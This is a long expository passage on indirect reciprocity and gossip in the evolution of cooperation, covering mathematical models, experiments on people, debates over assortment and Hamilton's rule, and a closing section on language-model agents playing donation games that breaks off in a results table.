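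Since τ is the number of rounds divided by group size, larger groups need more rounds of peer gossip to reach the same τ. Stern judging needs about 12 rounds in a group of 100 and 118 in a group of 1,000. In an infinitely large population, no finite amount of peer gossip would change the level of agreement. This supports Murase and Hilbe's suggestion that the difficulty of agreeing limits the size of cooperative groups. A single source avoids the problem because the required chance of consulting her doesn't depend on group size.

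The effort of gossiping also matters, and the model leaves it out. In a group of 100, each player hears about 12 opinions for every game she plays as a donor. If the time and attention for each opinion take only 0.05 off her payoff, she loses about 0.6 per game, over a quarter of the roughly 2.2 she gains from mutual help when gossip is at the minimum. With a single source she would lose less than 0.02. Large communities therefore have a strong reason to rely on a few well-known sources, even though those sources can mislead many people at once.

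Peer gossip produces full agreement only if anyone can talk to anyone. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) examines populations divided into gossip groups, whose members agree with each other but not necessarily with outsiders. As the number of groups rises, average reputations fall quickly and cooperation can become unstable under stern judging or shunning, but under simple standing cooperation stays stable with any number of groups.

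We can estimate how division into groups affects stern judging from the minimum for peer gossip. If a population is divided into K equal groups, two random people belong to the same group with probability 1/K, so they disagree 1 − 1/K times as often as they would if opinions were independent. With μ = 0.02, discriminators can resist defectors in a population of up to three groups if b = 2c, and up to eight if b = 5c. The limit is higher if people deal mostly with members of their own group.

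### Do people act on gossip?

These models assume that people believe what they hear. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) tested whether gossip influences real decisions, with 14 groups of nine students. The students played a computer game in which donors decided whether to give money to a partner. Donors could see a record of the partner's earlier decisions as a donor, a short comment about the partner, or both. Students wrote comments about each other's behaviour. *Facts are no match for gossip* (2007), which quotes a press account, gives two examples in German, one calling a partner a "generous player" and the other a "nasty miser".

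The comments worked well as a substitute for observation. Most students truthfully described what they had seen, and wrote more positively about people who had helped than about people who had not. Readers understood the comments as the writers intended, and gave more often after positive comments than after negative ones.

The researchers also tested gossip that added no facts. They showed donors a partner's record along with comments the researchers had written, and the comments still influenced the donors. According to another press account, *facts prove no match for gossip it* (2007), praise could persuade donors to reward a partner who had been consistently mean, and a malicious comment could make them refuse a consistently generous one. Sommerfeld found this surprising, since donors who already had all the information had no rational reason to care about the comments.

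However, a comment that adds nothing about what the partner did still tells a donor what somebody else thinks of him. As with pleasing, following other people's opinions may protect her reputation even when she knows they are wrong. Donors may also have doubted their own reading of the record, or assumed that the writer knew something they didn't. The finding is consistent with all three explanations.

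People who follow gossip against the evidence are easy to manipulate, but hearing from more people seems to help. In a follow-up experiment, Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, compared how students responded to one comment, several comments and direct observation. With several comments, students were less at risk of being misled and better able to direct their help towards cooperators.

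### When gossip spreads only locally

In the experiments, the researchers delivered comments directly to the donors who needed them. Outside the laboratory, nobody ensures that gossip reaches the people who need it. Majewski and Giardini (2025), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, cite a study of organisations in which gossip occurred in only about 1 per cent of the possible combinations of speaker, listener and subject. They built an agent-based model, which simulates each individual, to test whether such selective gossip still supports cooperation.

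The agents play a trust game instead of a donation game. One agent chooses how much to send another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides whether to return some of it. Between 16 and 36 agents play ten rounds, and each is permanently either a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators refuse to cooperate with anyone whose reputation is below a threshold. In the basic version, defectors always cheat.

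Majewski and Giardini compared two ways of spreading information. In one, all agents see the average of everyone's experience with each agent. In the other, gossip travels along friendships and antipathies recorded in real organisations. Whether an agent passes a story on depends on how she gets along with the listener and the story's subject, and on whether the story is favourable. After each round, gossip usually spreads about no more than ten agents.

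Cooperators ended up richer than defectors in 43 per cent of runs when everyone shared the same information, but in only 31 per cent when gossip spread locally. With local gossip, cooperators often met defectors they had heard nothing bad about, and trusted them. The population as a whole was still richer than with shared information, because every transfer tripled in value and less informed cooperators made more transfers. Defectors received most of the gain, earning about 8 units more, while cooperators earned about half a unit more.

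Local gossip still helped cooperators identify defectors. Those who relied only on their own experience needed about ten times as many games to do so equally well.

### Why the models reach different conclusions

The main difference is whether gossip about a person reaches the people who will deal with him. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, everyone has already observed everyone and anyone can talk to anyone, so gossip only has to bring opinions into agreement, and a modest amount is enough. In the model of Majewski and Giardini, many agents have never met the partner they are about to play, so they need gossip to learn about him. An agent far from a defector's victims in the friendship network may never hear about him, however accurate the gossip is.

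The complicated rules about who tells what to whom seem to matter less. When Majewski and Giardini replaced them with simple spreading through the same kind of network, the results changed little. Giving everyone full information did help cooperators. This is closer to broadcasting than to gossip, and resembles the public gossip that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies among language-model agents.

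The 31 per cent figure doesn't show that local gossip makes cooperation unstable. Defectors usually did better even when everyone had the same information, so other features of the game explain much of their success. Agents also never change type, so the simulations measure which type gets richer over ten rounds, not which strategy would spread. The model also doesn't test the norms for which agreement matters most, because cooperators don't consider whether a refusal was justified.

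Choosing partners can partly make up for the limited reach of gossip. When agents could drop the worst partner they had met and link to the best one they had heard of, cooperators did much better against defectors than when partners were random. An agent who can choose partners needs to hear about only a few good ones, rather than about everyone it might have to play with.

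## When second-hand information can be trusted

The models of gossip described so far mostly leave out lying. Gossip can be an easy and sufficient substitute for observation only if passing on a report takes little effort, most people tell the truth, listeners recognise false reports, and mistakes don't build up as stories spread.

### Why people gossip at all

Known gossips can earn contempt, and the people they talk about may take revenge. Researchers often describe gossip as having almost no downside for the gossiper, but Giardini and Wittek (2019), in *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip*, argue that the evidence for this is scant and comes mostly from a few old field studies of recorded conversations. They give the example of Harvey Weinstein, whose misconduct many people knew about for years before it became public. If people keep quiet about those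 who can hurt them, donors hear least about the most powerful offenders.

Even a small cost brings back the free-rider problem. Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, suggest that gossips benefit because people treat them well for fear of what they might say. In their simulations, each agent either gossips or doesn't, and follows one of six rules for cooperating. "Opportunists", for example, cooperate only with gossips. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. According to *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, 90 per cent of agents ended up gossiping and 78 per cent cooperating. About 18 per cent were opportunists. When agents couldn't behave differently towards gossips, gossiping brought no personal benefit and didn't spread.

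*The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Pan, 2021) presents an earlier version of the model that included a cost of gossiping. When gossip only spread information, a cost of 1 per cent of the cost of cooperating sharply reduced the number of gossips. When it also deterred selfish treatment, many gossips remained at a cost of 5 per cent. This incentive resembles the one in Santos and colleagues' model, where donors help recipients who they expect will report them.

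This explanation has several weaknesses. Opportunists have to know who gossips, and someone might get the same good treatment just by seeming talkative. Pan found that deterrence also makes gossip less accurate, because opportunists behave well in front of the people who will describe them to others. Cooperation rose anyway, but opportunists may treat a listener who doesn't gossip worse than the gossip suggested. Most importantly, the agents in Pan's thesis always gossip honestly. People who fear gossips have just as much reason to treat a liar well, so deterrence can explain why people gossip but not why they tell the truth.

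A simpler explanation for gossip is that people enjoy it. Wittek and Giardini, in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, argue that enjoyment drives most gossip, which therefore has only weak effects on reputations. Data from everyday life support this only in part. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day for ten days, asking about the last time they had told or heard something about an absent person. Of the 5,284 reports, only 14.8 per cent concerned a broken norm or rule, but about 61 per cent contained information about how trustworthy the person was. Gossip shared for fun may therefore still give a donor useful information.

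### When tellers have a reason to lie

Whether someone tells the truth may depend on how much she cares about the people involved. In *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) model a teller with a stake in both the listener and the target of the gossip. A stake is positive if she benefits when the other person does well, and negative if that person is a rival.

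Suppose Carl is about to decide whether to help Ben, and asks Ann about him. Carl believes whatever he hears and helps only cooperators. If Ann praises Ben, Ben gains b and Carl loses c. Let v_T be Ann's stake in Ben, the target, and v_L her stake in Carl, the listener. She does better to praise Ben if

v_T b > v_L c,

and to call him a defector if the inequality is reversed.

This condition doesn't depend on Ben's behaviour, so Ann says the same thing whether he is a cooperator or a defector. With b = 5 and c = 1, if she has a positive stake in both men, she will expose Ben as a defector only if her stake in Carl is more than five times her stake in Ben. If she cares about them equally, she will vouch for Ben even if he has never helped anyone. Carl would be better off ignoring her, but Wu and colleagues assume that listeners believe everything they are told.

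The result is so bleak because Carl gains nothing in a single donation game from helping anyone, even a cooperator. In a stag hunt, a player does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so a teller who cares only about the listener has a reason to be honest about both.

Carl's own reputation can have a similar effect. Suppose everyone else uses stern judging and already knows that Ben is bad, so Carl would lose his good label by helping him. Ann, who cares about the two equally, weighs a gain of 5 for Ben against a total loss of 6 for Carl and tells the truth. If Ben is good, helping him benefits both men, so she also tells the truth. Under simple standing, Carl would lose only 1 by helping a bad recipient, so Ann would still lie for Ben. Stern judging may therefore encourage honest gossip if people already agree on who is good and who is bad.

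Wu and colleagues found few studies to compare with their predictions, but the results of those studies were consistent with them. For example, people were more likely to describe a rival's good behaviour as bad, and to lie to members of another group when the truth would have helped them. But rivalry and group membership are only rough measures of a person's stake.

The Dutch reports are harder to interpret. Participants rated the value of their relationship with the person they were gossiping with at about 70 out of 100. They rated their relationship with the target at 30 when the gossip was about a broken norm and at 51 when it wasn't. These ratings are consistent with people warning their friends about offenders, but also with people slandering those they dislike.

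Of the gossip reported, 35.9 per cent was negative, 32.6 per cent positive and 31.5 per cent neutral, which suggests that slander is not its main purpose. But participants may not have reported their more malicious gossip, and Dores Cruz and colleagues point out that their data can't show how much of the gossip was true.

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports that, in simulations, only well-meant gossip increased cooperation, and then only slightly and in groups whose members were already inclined to cooperate.

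### Rules about whom to believe

Listeners might protect themselves by being selective. Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, simulated players who met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each of the 39 strategies combined rules for playing the game, starting rumours and passing them on. These included "advisors", who cooperated and started rumours about defectors, and "liars", who defected and told others that they were cooperative.

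Advisors could usually keep liars out, even if the same two players seldom met again. They failed when true rumours were rare and false ones spread quickly. A more careful group still succeeded under those conditions by passing on only rumours from people who had cooperated with them. Liars invaded cooperators who relied on their own experience instead of rumours, so filtered gossip was better than no gossip.

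This filter works because the liars also defect, so they can be recognised by their own behaviour. It does not protect Ann from someone who always helps her but lies to her about Ben.

Ann could guard against such people by judging how reliable people are as gossips separately from how they behave as partners. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) tests this in groups of 200 agents who start by cooperating about half the time. Everyone gossips truthfully in some groups, while in others everyone describes every target as a defector.

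When listeners believed the malicious gossip, cooperation collapsed. It also collapsed when they recognised the malice and stopped cooperating with the gossips, because they were refusing people who might otherwise have been good partners. When listeners recognised the malice and only stopped believing the gossips, cooperation stayed at its initial level. The best response to a liar in these simulations is to ignore what he says and keep cooperating with him as long as he cooperates. Because nobody changes strategy in the model, it doesn't show whether lying would spread if it went unpunished.

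The simulations also fix the chance that listeners recognise a gossip's motive, without explaining how. Evidence is mixed on whether people can recognise these motives. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* cites Fonseca and Peters (2021), who found that people are good at detecting gossips' lies, but also cites other studies in which people often misread gossips' intentions.

In everyday life, people seem to believe most of the gossip they hear. The Dutch participants rated 63 per cent of it as definitely true, and their average rating was 6.4 out of 7. They were only slightly more sceptical when the speaker and the target had conflicting interests. They may have been gullible, but their trust would also be reasonable if most of what their friends told them was true.

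### Several sources or one

Hearing the same thing from several people can be a good reason to believe it, depending on where they got their information.

Suppose that one person in ten is bad, and that witnesses describe people correctly 90 per cent of the time. If a witness tells Ann that Ben is bad, the probability that he really is bad is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent.

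If a second witness, who has judged Ben independently, tells her the same thing, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 90 per cent.

Now suppose the second person only heard the story from the first and would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Ann has learned nothing new, so the probability is still 50 per cent, and it would be the same if ten people repeated the story. If she can't tell whether the second person is a witness or a repeater, and thinks both equally likely, the probability is about 63 per cent.

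Repetition is especially misleading when reports conflict. Suppose two people say that Ben is bad and one says that he is good. If all three are independent witnesses, the probability that he is bad is 50 per cent. If the first two got their story from the same witness, there is only one independent report on each side, so the reports cancel out and the probability returns to its initial 10 per cent.

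A repeated story can carry some extra evidence if people check it before passing it on, or pass on only what they find plausible. But Ann has to know how the story reached her, and people don't report this reliably. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, studied why people often attribute a rumour to a knowledgeable person two steps away from them, even when this is inaccurate. If everyone who repeats a rumour says that it came from a friend of a friend, a long chain of retellings looks short, and a single source can look like several.

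*Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip* indicates that people consider the number of sources from an early age. The Dutch adults, however, were no more likely to believe gossip they had heard from several people. They may have suspected that the stories had a common origin, but most already believed what they heard so firmly that further reports could hardly have strengthened their belief.

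Ann could also give more weight to her own experience and to people she knows. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* describes a model in which cooperation was high and stable when people followed their own opinion or their friends', and cooperated when the two opinions differed. It is easier to ask friends where a story came from, but they are likely to have heard it from each other.

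### How errors and bias add up

Each retelling is another opportunity for a mistake. If each telling reverses the verdict on Ben with probability μ, the chance that it is still correct after n tellings is

½[1 + (1 − 2μ)ⁿ].

If each telling has a probability μ = 0.02 of reversing a report, the report has a 98 per cent chance of being correct after one telling and 83 per cent after ten. At μ = 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent after one telling and 66 per cent after five. Long chains are therefore unreliable even if everyone is honest. Most everyday gossip doesn't travel that far. Three quarters of the Dutch reports concerned something the speaker knew at first hand.

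Bias doesn't need a long chain to do damage. Consider a public system with a single gossip whom everyone believes. Let α be the chance that she gives a bad name to someone who deserves a good one, and β the chance that she gives a good name to someone who deserves a bad one. Among discriminators, the condition for helping a good recipient, (1 − 2μ)b > c, then becomes

(1 − α − β)b > c.

False blame and false praise equally weaken the incentive to help, but they have different effects on how much people help. The table shows this for a population of discriminators with b = 5 and c = 1.

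| Kind of gossip | α | β | Expected later benefit of helping a good recipient | Good opinions under simple standing or stern judging | Good opinions under image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 98% | 50% |
| Negative bias | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 80% | 9% |
| Positive bias | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 98% | 91% |

Negative gossip is especially harmful under image scoring, where false blame sets off a chain reaction of refusals to help. Positive gossip interrupts the chain reaction by restoring some people's good reputations. The other two norms already prevent the chain reaction, so under them false praise does little for cooperation and makes defection slightly more attractive.

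Too much praise weakens the incentive to help as much as too much blame does. Once α and β add up to 0.8 or more, a donor no longer gains by helping. If the gossip condemns everybody, cooperation stops at once, as it did in the simulations where listeners believed malicious gossip. If she praises everybody, discriminators keep helping, but defectors can spread because nobody hears anything bad about them.

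When opinions are private, it also matters who hears the gossip. False praise that only some people hear can create disagreement, as private forgiveness does, while praise that everyone hears can reduce it. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, biased gossip could help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

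## Whether indirect reciprocity works by assortment between cooperators

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they often carry the same gene for helping. Reputation may have a similar effect among unrelated people by directing help to other cooperators. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that altruism can spread, whether through kinship, reciprocity or any other route, only if its carriers receive enough more help than other individuals to make up for what they lose by helping.

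### What would have to be correlated

In the donation game, the claim is a comparison of payoffs. Suppose the carriers of a strategy help in a share x₁ of their turns as donor and receive help in a share y₁ of their turns as recipient. For everyone else, the shares are x₂ and y₂. The carriers earn more if

b(y₁ − y₂) > c(x₁ − x₂).

If they also help more than others do, this becomes

rb > c, where r = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂).

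Hamilton's rule has the same form, with r as relatedness. Here r is the extra help carriers receive for each extra act of help they give. The biologist David Queller derived a general version of this measure in 1985.

Three kinds of correlation are easy to confuse here:

- **Matching:** cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines relatedness in this way, as a cooperator's chance of having a cooperator for a partner minus a defector's chance.
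- **Help:** people who help more also receive more help, whoever they meet.
- **Shared strategy:** people help those who have the same strategy as themselves more than they help others.

Fletcher and Doebeli's claim is about assortment in the help that individuals receive, and this section uses the word in the same sense. Most models of indirect reciprocity draw pairs at random, so cooperators are not preferentially matched with each other. Gaudeul and colleagues consider this a reason to study indirect reciprocity, since it requires weaker assumptions about matching than other explanations of cooperation do.

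### The case for assortment

Fletcher and Doebeli begin with groups whose members can each give up c to produce a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. Within any group, defectors do better than contributors, but contributors can do better across the whole population if they tend to be in groups with more contributors. In groups of ten, with b = 5 and c = 1, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back only 0.5 from her own contribution. To do better than the average defector, she needs, on average, more than one extra contributor among her nine partners compared with the defector's nine.

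A thought experiment shows that helpers and recipients don't need to share a strategy. Two different genes, A and B, each make their carriers help. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and defectors with other defectors. No gene benefits another copy of itself, but both helping genes spread because their carriers receive help and defectors don't.

*Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism* (Fletcher and Zwick, 2006) shows with direct reciprocity that matching isn't necessary either. Its model pairs Tit For Tat players and unconditional defectors (ALLD) at random for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds and half of the players use each strategy. Both types meet Tit For Tat players equally often, so relatedness in the genetic sense is 0. But a Tit For Tat partner gives ten acts of help to another Tit For Tat player and only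 one to a defector. On average, Tit For Tat players receive 4.5 more acts of help than defectors and give 5.5 more, so r is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Queller's version of Hamilton's rule correctly predicted how large the benefit had to be for Tit For Tat to spread.

The partner's behaviour correlates with the player's strategy because the partner responds to what the player does. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* describes this as an indirect genetic effect, in which one individual's genes influence another's behaviour.

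Fletcher and Zwick list reputation as a possible source of assortment but don't model it. The equation Murase and Hilbe derived for independent opinions fills this gap. Its slope, P_b, is the extra help a player receives for each extra act of help she gives. Therefore, r equals P_b for any two strategies in a population of discriminators, and rb > c becomes bP_b > c.

The table shows how often each kind of player receives help in such a population when observers assign the wrong label 2 per cent of the time.

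| Assessment rule | ALLD receives help | Discriminators receive help | ALLC receives help | Slope, P_b | bP_b if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 2% | 50% | 98% | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Simple standing | 14% | 87.5% | 98% | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under simple standing, discriminators help 87.5 per cent of the time and defectors never do. Discriminators also receive help 73.5 percentage points more often than defectors, which is 0.84 times the difference in how often the two groups give it (73.5/87.5). Most of the help goes to people who help, even though everyone meets at random. Under stern judging, helpers receive no more help than defectors.

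Reputation also avoids a weakness of green-beard genes, which give their carriers both a visible mark and a tendency to help others with the mark. Cheats who have the mark but don't help can invade a population of carriers. *Symmetry-based reciprocity* classes indirect reciprocity as a related mechanism in which the mark is cooperativeness itself. Cheats therefore lose the mark when they don't help, provided that reputations reflect what people do.

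### Is it a separate mechanism?

Sigmund (2012) follows Martin Nowak's well-known classification of five mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation: indirect reciprocity, kin selection, direct reciprocity, network structure and group selection. Each has its own condition, which for indirect reciprocity is q > c/b. If reputation were just another way to produce assortment, listing it separately might seem unnecessary.

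The payoffs behind these conditions show what the classification adds. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets them out for each mechanism. For indirect reciprocity, discriminators recognise a defector with probability q and help everyone else. If they make up a share z of the population, their payoffs imply that

r = qz/[1 − q(1 − z)].

When nearly everyone discriminates, r equals q, so rb > c becomes Nowak's condition, qb > c. When discriminators are rare, r is close to 0. If q = 0.5, for example, r is 0.5 when everyone discriminates, 0.2 when a quarter of the population does and 0.09 when a tenth does.

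In the corresponding payoffs for kin selection, helping is favored when rb > c, whether helpers are common or rare. A gene for helping siblings can spread from a low starting frequency because siblings are genetically similar however rare the gene is. Reputation, by contrast, produces assortment only if enough people already act on it. That is a good reason to treat the two mechanisms separately, even though both must satisfy the same inequality.

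Fletcher and Doebeli could accept this, because they regard kin selection and reciprocity as theories about different sources of assortment. They object only to treating one way of counting fitness as a separate cause.

### Does assortment explain anything?

Critics can also object that the correlation results from discriminators refusing to help defectors, which they can do only if they have information about their partners. Someone who knows only that r is 0.84 doesn't know what would raise or lower it.

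Fletcher and Doebeli admit that their framework doesn't specify where assortment comes from, and they call finding its sources "the real problem of altruism". Their condition can still rule out some explanations. If helpers don't receive more help than defectors under a reputation system, that system can't sustain costly helping in the donation game, however accurate or widely used it is.

A theory of norms has to explain the size of r. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* makes this criticism of the condition q > c/b, which resembles Hamilton's rule but doesn't show what a norm needs in order to promote cooperation. In that model, help and reputation can take any value from 0 to 1, and everyone starts out fully cooperative. Let a be how strongly a donor's reputation responds to a small change in how much she helps, s how strongly the help she receives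 responds to her reputation, and m how much of her earlier reputation carries over. For norms like the leading eight, cooperation resists slightly less generous rivals if

b × as/(1 − m) > c.

The fraction takes the place of r. Under the leading eight, a = s = 1 and m = 0, so the condition becomes b > c. If a and s were both 0.5, b would have to exceed 4c. Assortment depends on two links, from acts to reputations and from reputations to help, and it disappears if either is missing. The formula is more informative than the correlation because each link can be strengthened in a different way. A community could strengthen the first by improving its records, and the second by getting donors to attend to them more.

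### Why discriminators persist

A high r can be bad for discriminators. Image scoring has the highest slope in the table, yet under it ALLC players earn 3.9 in a population of discriminators, who earn only 2. This kind of assortment can explain why people help, but not why they keep discriminating.

Supporters can answer that r must be calculated separately for each rival. Suppose everyone uses simple standing and opinions are public, with 2 per cent of labels wrong. Compared with a defector, discriminators give and receive much more help, and r is 0.96. Compared with ALLC players, r is 0, because ALLC players also help the 2 per cent of recipients whom discriminators refuse, and get nothing extra in return. Helping is therefore worthwhile when the recipient is good and not when the recipient is bad, which is what discriminators need.

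This answer works only if r differs between rivals, and when opinions are independent, r is the same for every pair of strategies. Discriminators therefore also need opinions that partly agree. The claim that cooperators' benefits go to other cooperators omits this requirement.

### When refusing earns help

Justified defection seems to contradict the claim more directly, since it lets people keep or improve their reputations by not helping. Under stern judging with public opinions and the same error rate, discriminators give and receive help 98 per cent of the time. An ALLC player always helps but receives help only 96 per cent of the time, because observers disapprove when she helps people with bad reputations. Comparing the two gives r = −0.96, which is negative because the more generous player receives less help.

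Fletcher and Doebeli's condition still holds, because it requires only that carriers do better on average, not that every act of help earns a return. Defectors in this population receive help about 4 per cent of the time, so discriminators have an r of 0.96 relative to them.

Even so, "assortment between cooperators" is a slightly misleading description of indirect reciprocity, because reputation brings help to people who follow the norm. These people are also the most reliable helpers when the norm requires helping most others, but following a norm doesn't always mean helping others. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, for instance, people can lose all help for not contributing to a useless project.

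### Two test cases

A population of discriminators with no defectors shows the difference between an observed correlation and its cause. If opinions are public and nobody makes mistakes, everyone gives and receives help every time, just as in a population of ALLC players. Since nobody helps more than anyone else, there is no correlation to measure, and r is undefined (0/0).

The two populations differ only in how they would treat a defector. ALLC players would always help him, while discriminators would stop once his reputation was bad. Comparing him with the rest of the population gives r = 0 among ALLC players and r = 1 among discriminators. The way discriminators would respond to a refusal to help protects cooperation among them, even if nobody ever refuses.

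Supporters of the assortment view can reply that natural selection needs variation, so their condition applies only once a rival strategy appears. That is reasonable for a theory of which strategies spread. But it means that until one appears, nobody could tell from a record of who helped whom whether reputation was protecting the community.

Suppose a reputation system loses its information. If labels become unavailable and discriminators help everyone they know nothing about, defectors earn 5 and discriminators 4. If labels remain but no longer reflect what people do, as under stern judging with independent opinions, defectors earn 2.5 and discriminators 2. In the second case, discriminators are as selective as before, but they refuse helpers as often as defectors.

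Without information, both views predict that cooperation fails, since q or r falls to 0. But removing information doesn't change who meets whom, so the assortment that supported cooperation can't have come from matching. If it had, cooperation could have survived. For example, if 30 per cent of meetings were always between players with the same strategy and the rest were random, r would be 0.3 even without information, and players who helped everyone would do better than defectors.

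### Questions of definition

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as altruism. Some biologists reserve the word for acts that reduce the actor's own lifetime reproduction. They would describe a donor who gives up 1 to earn a reputation worth 5 as taking part in mutually beneficial cooperation, not altruism. Fletcher and Doebeli consider each act of help altruistic if it benefits someone else at a cost to the helper. Rosas (2010) argues in *Beyond inclusive fitness?* that their approach implies a new concept of altruism, cooperation that needs positive assortment between altruists to evolve, which would make assortment necessary for altruism by definition.

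The inequality at the start of this discussion is also true by definition, since it only compares what two strategies earn, so no model of the donation game could contradict it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* makes a similar point about the most general form of Hamilton's rule. It applies to every case of natural selection, so people can disagree about what, if anything, it explains. Biologists still argue about related questions. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026), for example, defends the standard way of calculating inclusive fitness against a proposed replacement.

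In Fletcher and Zwick's own results, whether there is assortment depends on how the interaction is described. They point out that one can treat all the rounds between two players as a single interaction. With ten rounds, b = 5 and c = 1, a Tit For Tat player then gives up 1 so that her partner gains 5, and each of them gets a bonus of 36 if both use Tit For Tat. Here there is no assortment, because players meet at random and each type always behaves in the same way. Tit For Tat spreads because of the bonus. Both descriptions predict that it will spread if it makes up more than 1/36 of the population, so observing which strategy spreads could not show that one is right and the other wrong.

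### Questions a model can settle

Models can show how much of r comes from matching and how much from information. *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation* (Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2018) models a population of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators who use image scoring. It separately varies how likely players are to meet their own type and how likely discriminators are to observe other discriminators.

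Cooperation could persist when players met mostly other types, or when discriminators mostly observed each other. In earlier models, meeting other types had usually made cooperation harder. More information sometimes helped defectors, and cooperation was less stable when getting information reduced discriminators' payoffs. These results count against the idea that reputation works by bringing cooperators together. They are compatible with Fletcher and Doebeli's claim, because cooperators can meet each other less often and still receive more help than defectors.

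A simple calculation suggests that matching and information also do different jobs. Let a share F of meetings be between players with the same strategy and the rest be random, and let discriminators recognise defectors with probability q. When discriminators are common, comparing them with rare defectors gives

r = 1 − (1 − F)(1 − q).

With b = 5 and c = 1, r must exceed 0.2. If F = 0.1 and q = 0.15, neither is enough alone, but together they give r = 0.235.

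When discriminators are rare, the result is

r = F/[F + (1 − F)(1 − q)].

Without matching, reputation can't get cooperation started, however good the information is. But good information greatly reduces the matching required. If discriminators know nothing about their partners, the amount of matching, F, has to exceed 20 per cent before they can spread among defectors. If they recognise 90 per cent of defectors, about 2.4 per cent is enough.

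## Reputation and gossip among language-model agents

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play the donation game. A researcher describes the rules in a prompt, and the LLM responds by helping or refusing. Unlike the players in mathematical models, LLM agents can gossip in ordinary language.

### The first experiments

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of twelve agents play a donation game. Six agents survived each generation and passed their strategies to newcomers. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, cooperation could emerge this way, but only from favourable starting conditions. The game had a known end, so a purely selfish player had no reason to help.

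Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet. Each agent keeps a written opinion, with a score from −1 to 1, of each agent it has met or heard about. It keeps another of how it thinks others see it. After an encounter, it updates these opinions and decides whether to gossip and whether to keep interacting with that partner. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing problem and an investment game, cooperation broke down without RepuNet and lasted with it.

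RepuNet affects both what agents know and whom they meet. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off exploiters. Removing any one component of RepuNet lowered cooperation, so reputation alone doesn't explain the result. The agents also preferred to pass on positive gossip. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human behaviour, although the Dutch adults described earlier reported about as much positive gossip as negative.

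### Gossip between selfish agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Shuhui Zhu and colleagues asked whether gossip works when the prompt tells every agent to care only about its own total payoff. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice. The theory compares three monitoring structures:

- **Private monitoring:** only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did.
- **Perfect public monitoring:** everyone sees every act.
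- **Public gossip:** only the two of them see the act, but the recipient posts a message about it that everyone can read.

Under private monitoring, helping can't bring any later help, so refusing is always best. Under public monitoring, suppose that everyone helps until somebody refuses, and that nobody helps after that. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on, for a total of

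−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 when b = 5 and c = 1. Zhu et al. derive the same condition for gossip if recipients report honestly.

The strategy in the gossip proof has the same weakness as image scoring, because donors who refuse to help defectors lose their own good reputations. Simple standing would fix this, and the public log has the information needed to apply it.

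Recipients also have little reason to be honest, because their messages don't affect their own payoffs. If posting a message had even a small cost k, recipients would get a higher payoff by staying silent, as in Suzuki and Kimura's model.

If every agent always refuses, none can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Always refusing therefore remains an equilibrium, as in the earlier models, even when γ is high enough to sustain cooperation. Gossip makes cooperation possible, but the theory doesn't predict whether agents will cooperate.

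Zhu's team tested eight models, each with five random seeds, in groups of nine agents with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Each of the 36 possible pairs met once, so each agent was the donor only four times. After each act, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a public message of under 150 words.

The table shows how often donors helped, in per cent. The prompt described the game as endless, except in the "known end" column. The main gossip runs included advice on how to look for an equilibrium, but the runs in the third column did not. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1.

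| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, no advice | Gossip, known end | One bit, agreed meaning | One bit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 98 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 91 | 0 | 47 | 26 |
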